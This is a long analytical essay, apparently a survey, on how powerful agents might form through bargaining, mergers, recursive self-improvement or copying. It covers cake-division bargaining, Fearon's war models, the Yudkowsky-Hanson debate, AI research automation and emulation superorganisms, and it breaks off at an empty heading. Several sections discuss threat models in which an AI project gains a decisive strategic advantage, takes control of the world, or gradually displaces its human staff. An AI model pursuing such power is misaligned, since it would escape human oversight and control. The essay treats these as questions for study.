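Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who models agents as coalitions, thinks the weighted sum is too rigid for real bargains. In his example, Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each has utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. If the merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, each cake adds more to the sum when it goes to Alice, so she gets all ten. Bob would get them all if his weight were larger. With equal weights, the agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and an outsider could bribe it with a crumb to move them all from one to the other. Alice and Bob might want the agent to value a fair split, but no choice of weights would make it do so.

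The agents could toss a coin to decide who gets the larger weight. Ngo objects that an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and that the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

Two commenters defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that someone whose utility really is proportional to cake has no objection to gambling. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 to spend, and a cake will cost 4 for one of them and 5 for the other, with equal chances of who gets the lower price. Alone, Alice would get 11.25 cakes on average. An agent that doesn't care who eats the cakes would spend all 100 on cakes for whoever has the lower price, so Alice would get 25 cakes half the time, or 12.5 on average. Bob would gain the same amount.

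The all-or-nothing results also disappear if each extra cake is worth less than the one before. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, a merged agent that weights Alice and Bob equally gives them five cakes each, and one that weights Alice twice as heavily as Bob gives her eight and him two.

The other commenter argued that any merger worth making must reach the Pareto frontier, and that mergers which reach it produce expected-utility maximisers. If the frontier is curved, as with square roots, the parties can choose weights. If it is straight, as in the original example, they can toss a coin to decide which agent to become. A fair coin gives each an average of five cakes, and a weighted coin could give Alice an average of seven and Bob three.

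Tossing the coin before the merged agent exists seems to answer Ngo's technical point, because only Alice and Bob have to want the toss. His practical objections are harder to answer. Each party has a reason to lie about what its cakes cost, and a party that learns it will get nothing has a reason to leave. An ally of Alice could also offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, so that Bob's money benefits her. Even if the deal holds, a coin toss for all ten cakes produces an agent with only the winner's goals. This looks like the winner absorbing the loser, although the loser accepted the risk.

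### Subagents that vote, bid and trade

Ngo's alternative is for the parties to bargain over how they will make decisions instead of over the decisions themselves. This is more practical when they can't foresee everything they will have to decide. He looks for procedures that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each party does best by following them honestly. In a familiar example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a reason to cut evenly even if neither trusts the other.

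Ngo calls an agent of this kind a *coalitional agent*. He imagines it as a set of *subagents*, each with its own beliefs and goals, that use different procedures for different jobs.

The subagents use a prediction market to form beliefs. A subagent that thinks rain is 70% likely will pay up to 0.70 for a share that pays 1 if it rains, and the market price serves as the whole agent's estimate. The subagents choose actions by auction. The highest bidder carries out its plan and collects whatever reward the plan earns, so a subagent that exaggerates its plan's value loses money when it wins.

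The subagents choose values by random ballot, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each. Each one's favourite is worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth 7 to both. If they vote for their favourites, each expects 5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. But if only one breaks the agreement, it expects (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 rather than 7. Even here, the better result for both depends on each keeping its promise. Ngo also acknowledges that voters might adopt extreme positions to extract concessions.

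He hopes that idealised bargainers would settle on something like this design, but describes the work as vague and tentative. A critic replied that an agent could act like a coalition without containing one, by working out what a coalition of other agents would endorse and then doing that.

In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would make agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside can enforce them. He suggests that if an agent breaks its past self's commitments, it has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This may give an agent that trades with itself over time a reason to keep its commitments, but it gives less reason to strangers who meet once. Ngo also cites the American states as a coalition that has long balanced its members' rights against the benefits of central power.

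In a comment on the same post, he separates two ideas that he had conflated. One is that an agent should respect the interests of agents that already exist. The other is that large agents grow by merging smaller ones rather than by creating new subagents. He says he mainly means the first, so his theory allows for a powerful agent that created its own subagents and never went through a cooperative phase.

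### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to agree on probabilities, and future partners often won't. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, studied this case in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and then, with Stuart Russell, in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). In the second paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't yet seen. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

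If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no fixed weights can produce it. A robot that puts more than two-thirds of the weight on Alice always gives her the cake, one that puts less than a third on her always gives it to Bob, and one in between always splits it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot could choose either of two options, but at least one person would still expect less than 27.

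To be Pareto-optimal, the robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the robot observes. Suppose both owners start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and an equal split scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

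Small differences in how well the owners predict events lead to large differences in their weights over time. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to each thing that happens and Bob gives 0.5, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2 with each observation. After twenty observations, it is 38 times its starting value. When the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

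An agent with shifting weights can still be unitary. Critch and Russell prove that it behaves like a single agent that doesn't know whether it is in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her goals matter, or one that works as Bob believes, where only his goals matter. The weights are its probabilities for the two worlds, and it updates them as it learns.

However, the gain from such a bet is partly an illusion. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would have given them 40 in total. An outsider who thought the colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each person 15 on average. Economists use the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement that exists only because the parties' beliefs conflict.

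Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the problem by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when its members agree on the probabilities. The group then maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, using a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, it would assign each colour equal probability and split the cake. Splitting may be wiser, but Alice and Bob would each expect to lose 7 compared with betting. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that, under two strong versions of the Pareto condition, a group can respect all its members' preferences only if they share a single set of probabilities.

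Critch and Russell's result also holds only if the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and keep the deal after they learn whose predictions were right. Once Bob has seen a red cake, he would rather renegotiate. But if the deal is binding, the party with the worse predictions may end up with almost no influence over an agent it helped create.

### Pools in which every member gains

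Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when combining agents benefits every one of them. In their model, an agent is a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, a choice that matches how developers train language models. The agents are combined by *logarithmic pooling*, which multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one.

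Suppose Alice and Bob usually choose the same restaurant but differ on where else to go. With equal weights, the pool takes the square root of the product of their probabilities.

| Restaurant | Alice | Bob | Logarithmic pool | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 90% | 90% | 93.8% | 90% |
| Thai | 9% | 1% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Mexican | 1% | 9% | 3.1% | 5% |

Alice's average utility rises from −0.358 when she chooses alone to −0.318 in the pool, and so does Bob's. They share a strong favourite, and pooling makes them choose it more often and the places only one of them likes less often. If they took a plain average of their probabilities instead, each would get −0.445, which is worse than choosing alone.

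Lee and colleagues prove that a plain average can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Logarithmic pooling can't either if there are only two outcomes. If Alice chose the Italian restaurant 90% of the time and Bob 60%, and the only alternative were staying home, the pool would choose it about 79% of the time, so Bob would gain but Alice would lose. With three or more outcomes everyone can gain, as in the table, but some agents are so incompatible that no weights would benefit them all.

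A merger that benefits a member also need not benefit all of that member's parts. If Alice were a combination of smaller agents, she could gain from joining Bob while one of those smaller agents lost. Similarly, a state could gain from joining a federation while one of its regions lost.

These results are exact, but the model leaves out much that would matter in a real merger. It compares the pool with what each agent would get if it alone decided the outcome, so it includes no rivals, threats or resources to divide. An agent's utility in the model also rises whenever its favourite outcome becomes more certain, even if the agent wanted some variety.

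Lee and colleagues also prove that logarithmic pooling can represent any agent as a combination of as many different subagents as one likes. So being able to describe an agent as a coalition is no evidence that it began as one.

### Private information and the incentive to lie

So far the parties have known each other's strength and wishes. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied what happens when they don't, using war as his example. He starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. For independent agents, a merger could be one such deal.

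But each side knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating them. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance. If Russia's estimate was 90%, and the land and the costs were as above, Russia would have wanted at least 80 and Japan at least 40, which is more than the 100 they had to divide. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't close the gap by sharing what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

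Lies can also distort a merger between friendly parties. Suppose a merged agent that weighs Alice's and Bob's utilities equally must choose between two projects. Alice prefers the first by 4 units and Bob prefers the second by 5, so the agent should choose the second. If the agent learns their utilities by asking, Alice can claim a preference of 6 to make it choose the first, and Bob can respond with a larger claim. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation of an item secret, and either could value it more, no voluntary procedure can ensure that every worthwhile sale happens without an outside subsidy. Bargainers who keep their preferences secret may therefore never reach the Pareto frontier.

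### Deals that a change in strength undoes

Even when nobody has any secrets, a deal can fail because of what Fearon calls a *commitment problem*. Both sides prefer an agreement to fighting, but at least one can't be trusted to keep it. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the other. Agents that planned to merge could face the same danger if one had to give up its defences before the other did.

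Fearon thinks that expected changes in strength cause trouble more often than the advantage of striking first. Suppose A and B dispute land that yields 10 a year, and a year's delay reduces the value of income by 10%, so the land is worth 100 today. War would cost each side 20, and the winner would keep all the land. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year, but a 70% chance from next year on.

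Once A is strong, B could expect only 30 − 20 = 10 from a war. A can then demand nine-tenths of the income, because B's remaining share of 1 a year is also worth 10 to B. Even if A gives B all of this year's income to keep the peace, B does far better by attacking now.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 10 | 50 |
| A takes 30% and B takes 70%, forever | 30 | 70 |
| B takes everything this year, then A takes 90% | 81 | 19 |

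Both sides prefer the permanent split to war. But A can't promise to honour it next year, so they fight. In general, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value today of one unit of income next year, and *c* is B's cost of war, measured in years of income from the land. Here the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. B attacks even though it doesn't fear an attack from A. What it fears is the peace it would have to accept later.

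Powell (2006) argues that the different commitment problems Fearon describes share one basic mechanism. For example, land can be a source of strength, so giving some away can cause the shift in power that lets the other side demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

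*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing to build a superintelligent machine. A state that expected a rival to succeed first might attack while it still could. Critch and Russell hope that AI systems designed for joint ownership would make states more willing to share one than to race.

Fearon's remedy is to limit the shift in strength. A state that is about to become stronger can give up some of the sources of its new power, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. A merger could be a more complete remedy, since the parties would become a single agent and would no longer have to rely on each other's promises. But they would have to merge before the shift, and the merger would have to be hard to undo.

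### Whether AI systems could merge cheaply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, argues that AI systems could overcome these obstacles much more easily than people can. An AI system might be able to show others exactly what it wants by opening its program to inspection, which a person can't do. If two systems had explicit utility functions, they could agree on weights and combine them into one. Even if they didn't trust each other's descriptions of their programs, they might still be able to build a new machine together, with each checking every step, and transfer their resources to it when both were satisfied. In the example of A and B, such a machine could apply the 30–70 split forever, whatever happened to their relative strength.

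The argument depends heavily on explicit utility functions, which future AI systems may not have. If a system's goals are spread through a large network of learned numbers, another system could read every number and still not know those goals. Dai makes a more general argument without this assumption. Designers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution could, and some of those minds should coordinate much better than people do. Groups of such minds would outcompete others, so designers would have a reason to look for them.

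A critic replied that most technologies haven't disrupted long-term trends in how people settle conflicts, so any improvement would probably be gradual. The critic also pointed out that cooperation is not always an advantage, because an agent can do better by enjoying its benefits and contributing nothing. Dai answered that he had in mind cooperation with some way of ensuring that it is mutual. That answer is sound, but his argument then depends on how well the agents can check one another.

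Shared goals would not be enough either. The economist Robin Hanson has observed that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Suppose two rescue teams want only to find a lost hiker, who is in one of two valleys. If the teams can't communicate and each picks a valley at random, they search the same one half the time. To coordinate, agents also need a common plan, and they need to know that their goals match and that the others are willing to cooperate. AI systems that had merged completely would have a common plan, but a merged system spread over many computers would still face the delays and faults of any distributed system.

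Some agents would also not want to merge, even if merging were reliable and took few resources. In the example, A gets 30 from the permanent split but 81 if it can reach next year in peace. It would merge now only because B would otherwise attack. If B couldn't attack, or didn't notice in time that A was growing stronger, A would do better to wait.

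## How one agent could grow without a cooperative phase

An agent that is growing stronger has a reason to delay a merger, and if it grows strong enough, it may never need one. It could grow by improving itself or by making copies of itself that keep working together. Neither route obviously requires an independent partner.

### A loop of improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can. Each new machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. People now call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, but disagree about what qualifies. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, some writers count any feedback from AI systems into AI research, while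 others require growth faster than exponential, or machines that do all the work without people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts only a chain of systems in which each helps produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

Suppose an improvement worth 10 helps researchers find another worth 5, which leads to one worth 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20. If an improvement worth 10 instead leads to one worth 12, and that to one worth 14.4, the total grows without limit. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the easy ideas run out, as well as on the machine's ability.

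A chain of successors is the growth of one agent only if each successor keeps the same goals. If a system designs a more capable successor with different goals, that successor is a separate agent and may become a rival.

### When a lead is decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources that would let one project take control of the whole world. A project with such a lead could form a singleton without anyone else's consent.

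Whether a lead becomes decisive depends partly on the speed of progress. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and may have time to act before its rival catches up. The leader would still need energy, factories and weapons, or some way to take over other people's. Rivals that saw this coming might also attack first, as B did in the example of the disputed land.

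### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how likely an agent is to grow this way in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expected "a fast, local increase in capability" that would leave one system far more intelligent than anything else around. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions. He pointed out that fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had led to enormous differences in what the two species can do. He argued that an AI could go further because it could rewrite the program doing the rewriting.

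Hanson also thought growth could become very fast, but he expected it to be widely shared. In his view, most progress comes from many small innovations made in many places. A project that tried to make everything for itself would fall behind projects that traded and copied, so the whole economy would speed up.

Yudkowsky's argument requires that improvements leak slowly to competitors. He argued that AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* partly supports him, since language models have no good way to pass knowledge to one another directly. But developers can transfer some knowledge indirectly by training one model on another's outputs. Bostrom gives another reason to expect secrecy, which is that competitors can hire or bribe the employees of a human project, whereas the parts of an AI system need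 not have goals that differ from the system's.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the role of leaks precisely. Each advance in AI makes further research easier by improving the tools, but harder by using up the easy ideas. Burtsev divides the first effect by the second. A laboratory's improvements build on themselves if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

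Suppose there are three identical laboratories. Let *a* be this number for the effect of a laboratory's advances on its own research, and *b* the number for their effect on each rival's. If all three advance together, each benefits from its own work and that of the two others, so the group speeds up when *a* + 2*b* is above 1. But if one laboratory gets slightly ahead, its extra advance returns *a* to itself and *b* to each rival, so its lead grows only when *a* − *b* is above 1.

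| *a* (own research) | *b* (each rival's research) | *a* + 2*b* | *a* − *b* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Improvements fade |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | All three speed up together, though none could alone |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | All three speed up together, though each could alone |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | The leader pulls ahead |

Yudkowsky's prediction requires the conditions in the last row. In the third row, each laboratory could take off by itself, but none pulls ahead because too much leaks. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for real laboratories, and Burtsev treats all the numbers in the model's scenarios as illustrations.

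The model also limits a lead's growth to a factor of at most *a* − *b* per development cycle, which is the time an improvement takes to reach the next system and make research easier. In the last row, with a half-year cycle, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. Doubling in weeks would require much shorter cycles or much stronger feedback. Burtsev adds that self-amplification can end when good ideas become scarce, so a leader might have to use its advantage before then.

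Yudkowsky's argument also depends on one project making most of what it needs. This looks doubtful at present, because AI laboratories buy their chips and electricity from others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped when developers also used more computing power. It gives an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With computing power fixed at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

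A project could still buy more chips with the money it earns. Like other firms, it can grow through trade without merging with its suppliers. Rival laboratories can also copy one another's ideas without cooperating. If Hanson is right, many agents grow at once, and some further step would have to join them into one.

### How much AI research AI systems do

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work of building AI their own systems now do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a change from people copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents writing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent in early 2025. Each engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic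 also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. The 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

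These figures show how heavily laboratories use their own systems, but they are weak evidence of how much those systems speed up research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and spending is an input to research rather than a result. METR tried a more direct test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already sped up the training 33-fold through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small further gains, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR roughly estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each additional 1%.

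In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare today's research agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low fruit. Such a robot saves a lot of work in a fresh orchard but very little in one that people have already picked over. If AI research agents are like this, anyone who judges them by their first contributions will overestimate what they can do later.

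### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. They trace how one improvement could lead to another. If researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, training a system of a given ability takes about 1% less computing. On past trends, this adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. The more capable system then adds to the research effort. They estimate that each 1% of extra research effort has eventually produced about 1% more efficiency.

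The loop sustains itself if the resulting gain in research effort is larger than the original 1%. This requires each point on the index to raise research effort by more than about 15%, since 0.065 × 15.4% is about 1%.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models released after the start of 2025 that are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a recent model made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage at the start of that period, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach 15% per point, it would have had to rise more than ninefold. At 9%, each 1% gain leads to about another 0.6%. If feedback stayed at that strength, it would eventually more than double the pace of progress that additional people and chips produce, but it would not keep progress accelerating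 without them.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The engineers probably overstated their gains. Workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same range. But the calculation also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and one recent estimate is ten times. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, and METR says that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

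Even an acceleration might be temporary or narrow. If training has two steps that take equally long and AI makes one of them almost instant, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast, and further progress depends on the other step. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at diplomacy, manufacturing or war. Such an agent would hardly have a decisive advantage unless it found a way to turn its narrow skill into broader ones.

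### Whether an AI company is a cooperative phase

For now, the loop is carried out by companies whose employees could resign. If one of those companies became powerful enough to control the world, most of its employees would have joined a firm that already existed, as most of Walmart's did. The company would have had a cooperative phase only in the loose sense that nearly every human organisation, including Qin, has had one.

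If the powerful agent is instead the AI system, its engineers are only its builders. We could tell the two cases apart by whether the system would keep improving without them. The results so far suggest that it wouldn't for long, so the agent now improving itself includes the engineers. Current AI research is therefore not yet an example of one agent growing alone, though it does show how such an agent could come about.

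*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the workforces of leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, the great majority of them AI agents. Each person's threat to resign would then matter less. The people could gradually lose their place in the larger agent without a merger or a conquest, as the café manager could once her company has recorded everything she knows.

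### Copies that would give themselves up

An agent that runs as software can also grow by copying itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. He argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group.

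One reason is productivity, since people work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. Suppose an emulation that has to rest and sleep does the equivalent of five hours of its best work in a day. A group could save the emulation in its best state, run a fresh copy for each short task and then delete that copy. The same computer would then do 24 hours of best work a day, almost five times as much. The group could also try different ways of teaching a skill on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape this scheme.

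Owners of skilled emulations would keep copying them until wages fell to the cost of running them. If renting a computer costs 10 a day, an ordinary emulation that earns 10 earns just enough to keep running. If members of a superorganism earn 12, they can bid the rent up to 12, which ordinary emulations can't pay. In an unregulated market, even a modest advantage could therefore let superorganisms replace nearly everyone else without needing an agreement with them.

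Shulman thinks some people already have suitable values. Some believe they would survive as long as a close enough copy did, and others would die for a cause if another copy could carry it on. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want those descendants to care about one another. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B helps C whenever C gains more than B loses.

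Superorganisms could also be dangerous in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That threat might not deter a superorganism, because it could soon replace the copies it lost, whereas a selfish individual would face a 90% chance of death.

### Contracts in place of shared values

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of these gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would run only as long as it earned enough to cover its running costs. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, without first being made loyal to a superorganism. Hanson also observed that values are shared much more within organisms and small teams than within nations, which suggests that agreement on values is hard to maintain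 on a large scale.

His best argument is that copies that do different jobs learn different skills, and there may be no way to merge their minds afterwards. Suppose three specialists each produce 100 units of work in their own jobs, while three copies of a single saved mind, one in each job, produce 80 each. The copies' shared values would then have to raise their total output by a quarter, from 240 to 300, to match the specialists.

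Hanson conceded that copies with the same training would coordinate more easily, and that organisations of emulations might therefore be somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason for them to grow as large as a civilisation. He seems right that much of the market argument doesn't need self-sacrifice. But contracts need someone to enforce them, and Shulman also had in mind situations where nobody can, such as war between states.

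### Copies and the size of organisations

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a person can. Dai starts from Coase's problem of why firms stop growing. Larger firms can spread their fixed costs over more output, but their managers and workers have their own aims, and the cost of keeping them in line rises faster than their number. Copies of one AGI with the same goals, however, could ask one another for the truth and believe the answer.

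A merger of monopolies shows what such a firm could gain. Suppose a part costs 10 to make and would be worth 25 to a manufacturer, but its only supplier charges 40. The manufacturer doesn't buy it, so a possible gain of 15 is lost. If the two merged into one firm whose divisions shared the same goal, one division would supply the part to the other at cost, and the firm would gain the 15.

In the earlier example of Coase's theory, buying a task costs 10 and directing the *n*th task costs 2 + 0.1*n*, so the firm directs 80 tasks. If conflicts of interest caused all of the increase in directing costs, copies with the same goals would remove it, and the firm could grow without limit. If conflicts caused three-quarters of it, directing the *n*th task would cost a firm of copies 2 + 0.025*n*, and the firm would stop at 320 tasks.

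Large organisations may also be hard to run for reasons other than conflicts of interest. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied to Dai that in his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that employees had the wrong aims. He said perfectly loyal copies could have the same difficulty. Dai answered that a huge firm could let its divisions work almost independently and step in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger problem. Dai remained unsure, partly because of Hanson's point that shared values are not enough.

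Dai's post also suggests that some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete those that refused. Shah objected that a less efficient country doesn't disappear, and that its voters could reject such a concentration of power. Dai thought the voters might succeed in blocking it, but that their country would then have less and less influence. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning about arguments like his own.

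### When copies drift apart

Identical copies of a program can still have conflicting interests. Copies designed to cure a disease have the same goal, but copies that each aim at their own survival are in conflict from the start if their computer has room for only one. Biological clones are different, because natural selection favours whatever spreads the genes they share.

Copies that start with the same goal can also come to want different things through experience. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance per day of its goal changing permanently. After a year, about 306 of them have changed. If the owner replaces every copy each night with a fresh one from the same saved state, only about one has changed by the end of any day. A single-cell bottleneck limits differences among an animal's cells in a similar way.

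Nightly replacement also erases what the copies learned that day, unless they can pass it on in some other form. Dai thought this problem would be worse for emulations than for AGI, because an AGI could probably learn a speciality and keep its original goals. Hanson doubted that values in a large mind are so easy to separate from the rest of it. If he is right, the copies would have to balance learning against staying united, and the best compromise might leave them with somewhat different goals.

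Whether a group of copies went through a cooperative phase depends on what the copies want and whether they are free to leave. *AGIs as collectives* points out that any useful AI system will probably end up as a group, because its owners will want many copies that share what they discover. But copies that want the same result have no separate interests to reconcile. If such a group became very powerful, it would be a counterexample to the strict claim, unless the original was itself formed by a merger. Selfish copies that were free to leave but stayed for mutual benefit would be in a cooperative phase, much like the daughters in an early insect colony, though they too would have started as one agent.

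Copying could also only postpone a cooperative phase. Shulman expected several superorganisms to arise in different countries and described how they could enforce treaties with one another. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, whose members would watch one another and be regularly reset to a saved state, so that no team could carry military secrets home. He thought arrangements like this could eventually unite the superorganisms in a singleton. Each superorganism would then have formed without independent partners, but the singleton would have begun as an agreement among them.

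## What current AI systems show

Shulman's superorganisms are hypothetical, but developers already run groups of AI agents. Most of these agents are *language models* (programs that produce text) with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Several agents can divide a task, check one another's work or argue about an answer. Some researchers expect groups like these to become generally intelligent before any single system does. Others have measured what a group can do that one agent can't.

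### A patchwork of weaker agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of weaker agents. They cite a 2019 model by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services with limited tasks rather than from one agent. In a patchwork, each agent passes on work that another can do better. To write a financial report, one agent might use a second to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code. The first agent would then combine the results, so the group could produce the report even if no agent could do so alone.

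One economic argument for groups of agents is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so customers will want cheaper specialists. Suppose the best model costs $10 per task, and a cheap one costs $1 and can handle nine tasks in ten. Sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it costs $19 for ten tasks instead of $100. The savings are a good reason to combine the two models, but in this example the combination can't do any task that the best model couldn't do alone. To be more capable than the best model, a group would have to spend the savings on more work or include specialists with abilities that the best model lacks.

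In late 2025 such gaps were easy to find. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model could reason like someone with a PhD on one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Most models also couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. But in May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. As single models improve, a group has fewer gaps to fill.

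A patchwork might not be a unitary agent either. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to a mature economy and call it a "state of affairs". They suggest recognising it by its ability to solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. But a city can do that too, and it rarely has one set of goals. They allow that some agents could form tighter groups, such as fully automated firms, and that the members might be copies of one model, which would reduce conflict among them. But a group of copies would look more like one agent that had stayed together than like a merger of separate agents. They also say only that AGI may begin as a patchwork, not that it must.

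### The appeal to history

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are more confident. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit rather than a better individual. Language let people build on knowledge they had not discovered themselves, and writing let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

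The history only partly fits this account. The brains of human ancestors tripled in size, a large improvement in the individual even if living in groups helped cause it. Evans and colleagues also appeal to the major evolutionary transitions, but animals and plants came from cells that stayed together after dividing.

The future they describe can also begin with one agent. An agent with a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives each copy part of the work, and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can make more copies. None of the copies needs to have been a separate agent beforehand.

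Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city, with billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents. If they are right, there might be a great deal of intelligence without any very powerful unitary agent. That would be a reason to worry less about such an agent, but we still would not know how one would have to begin.

### A mathematical case for specialists

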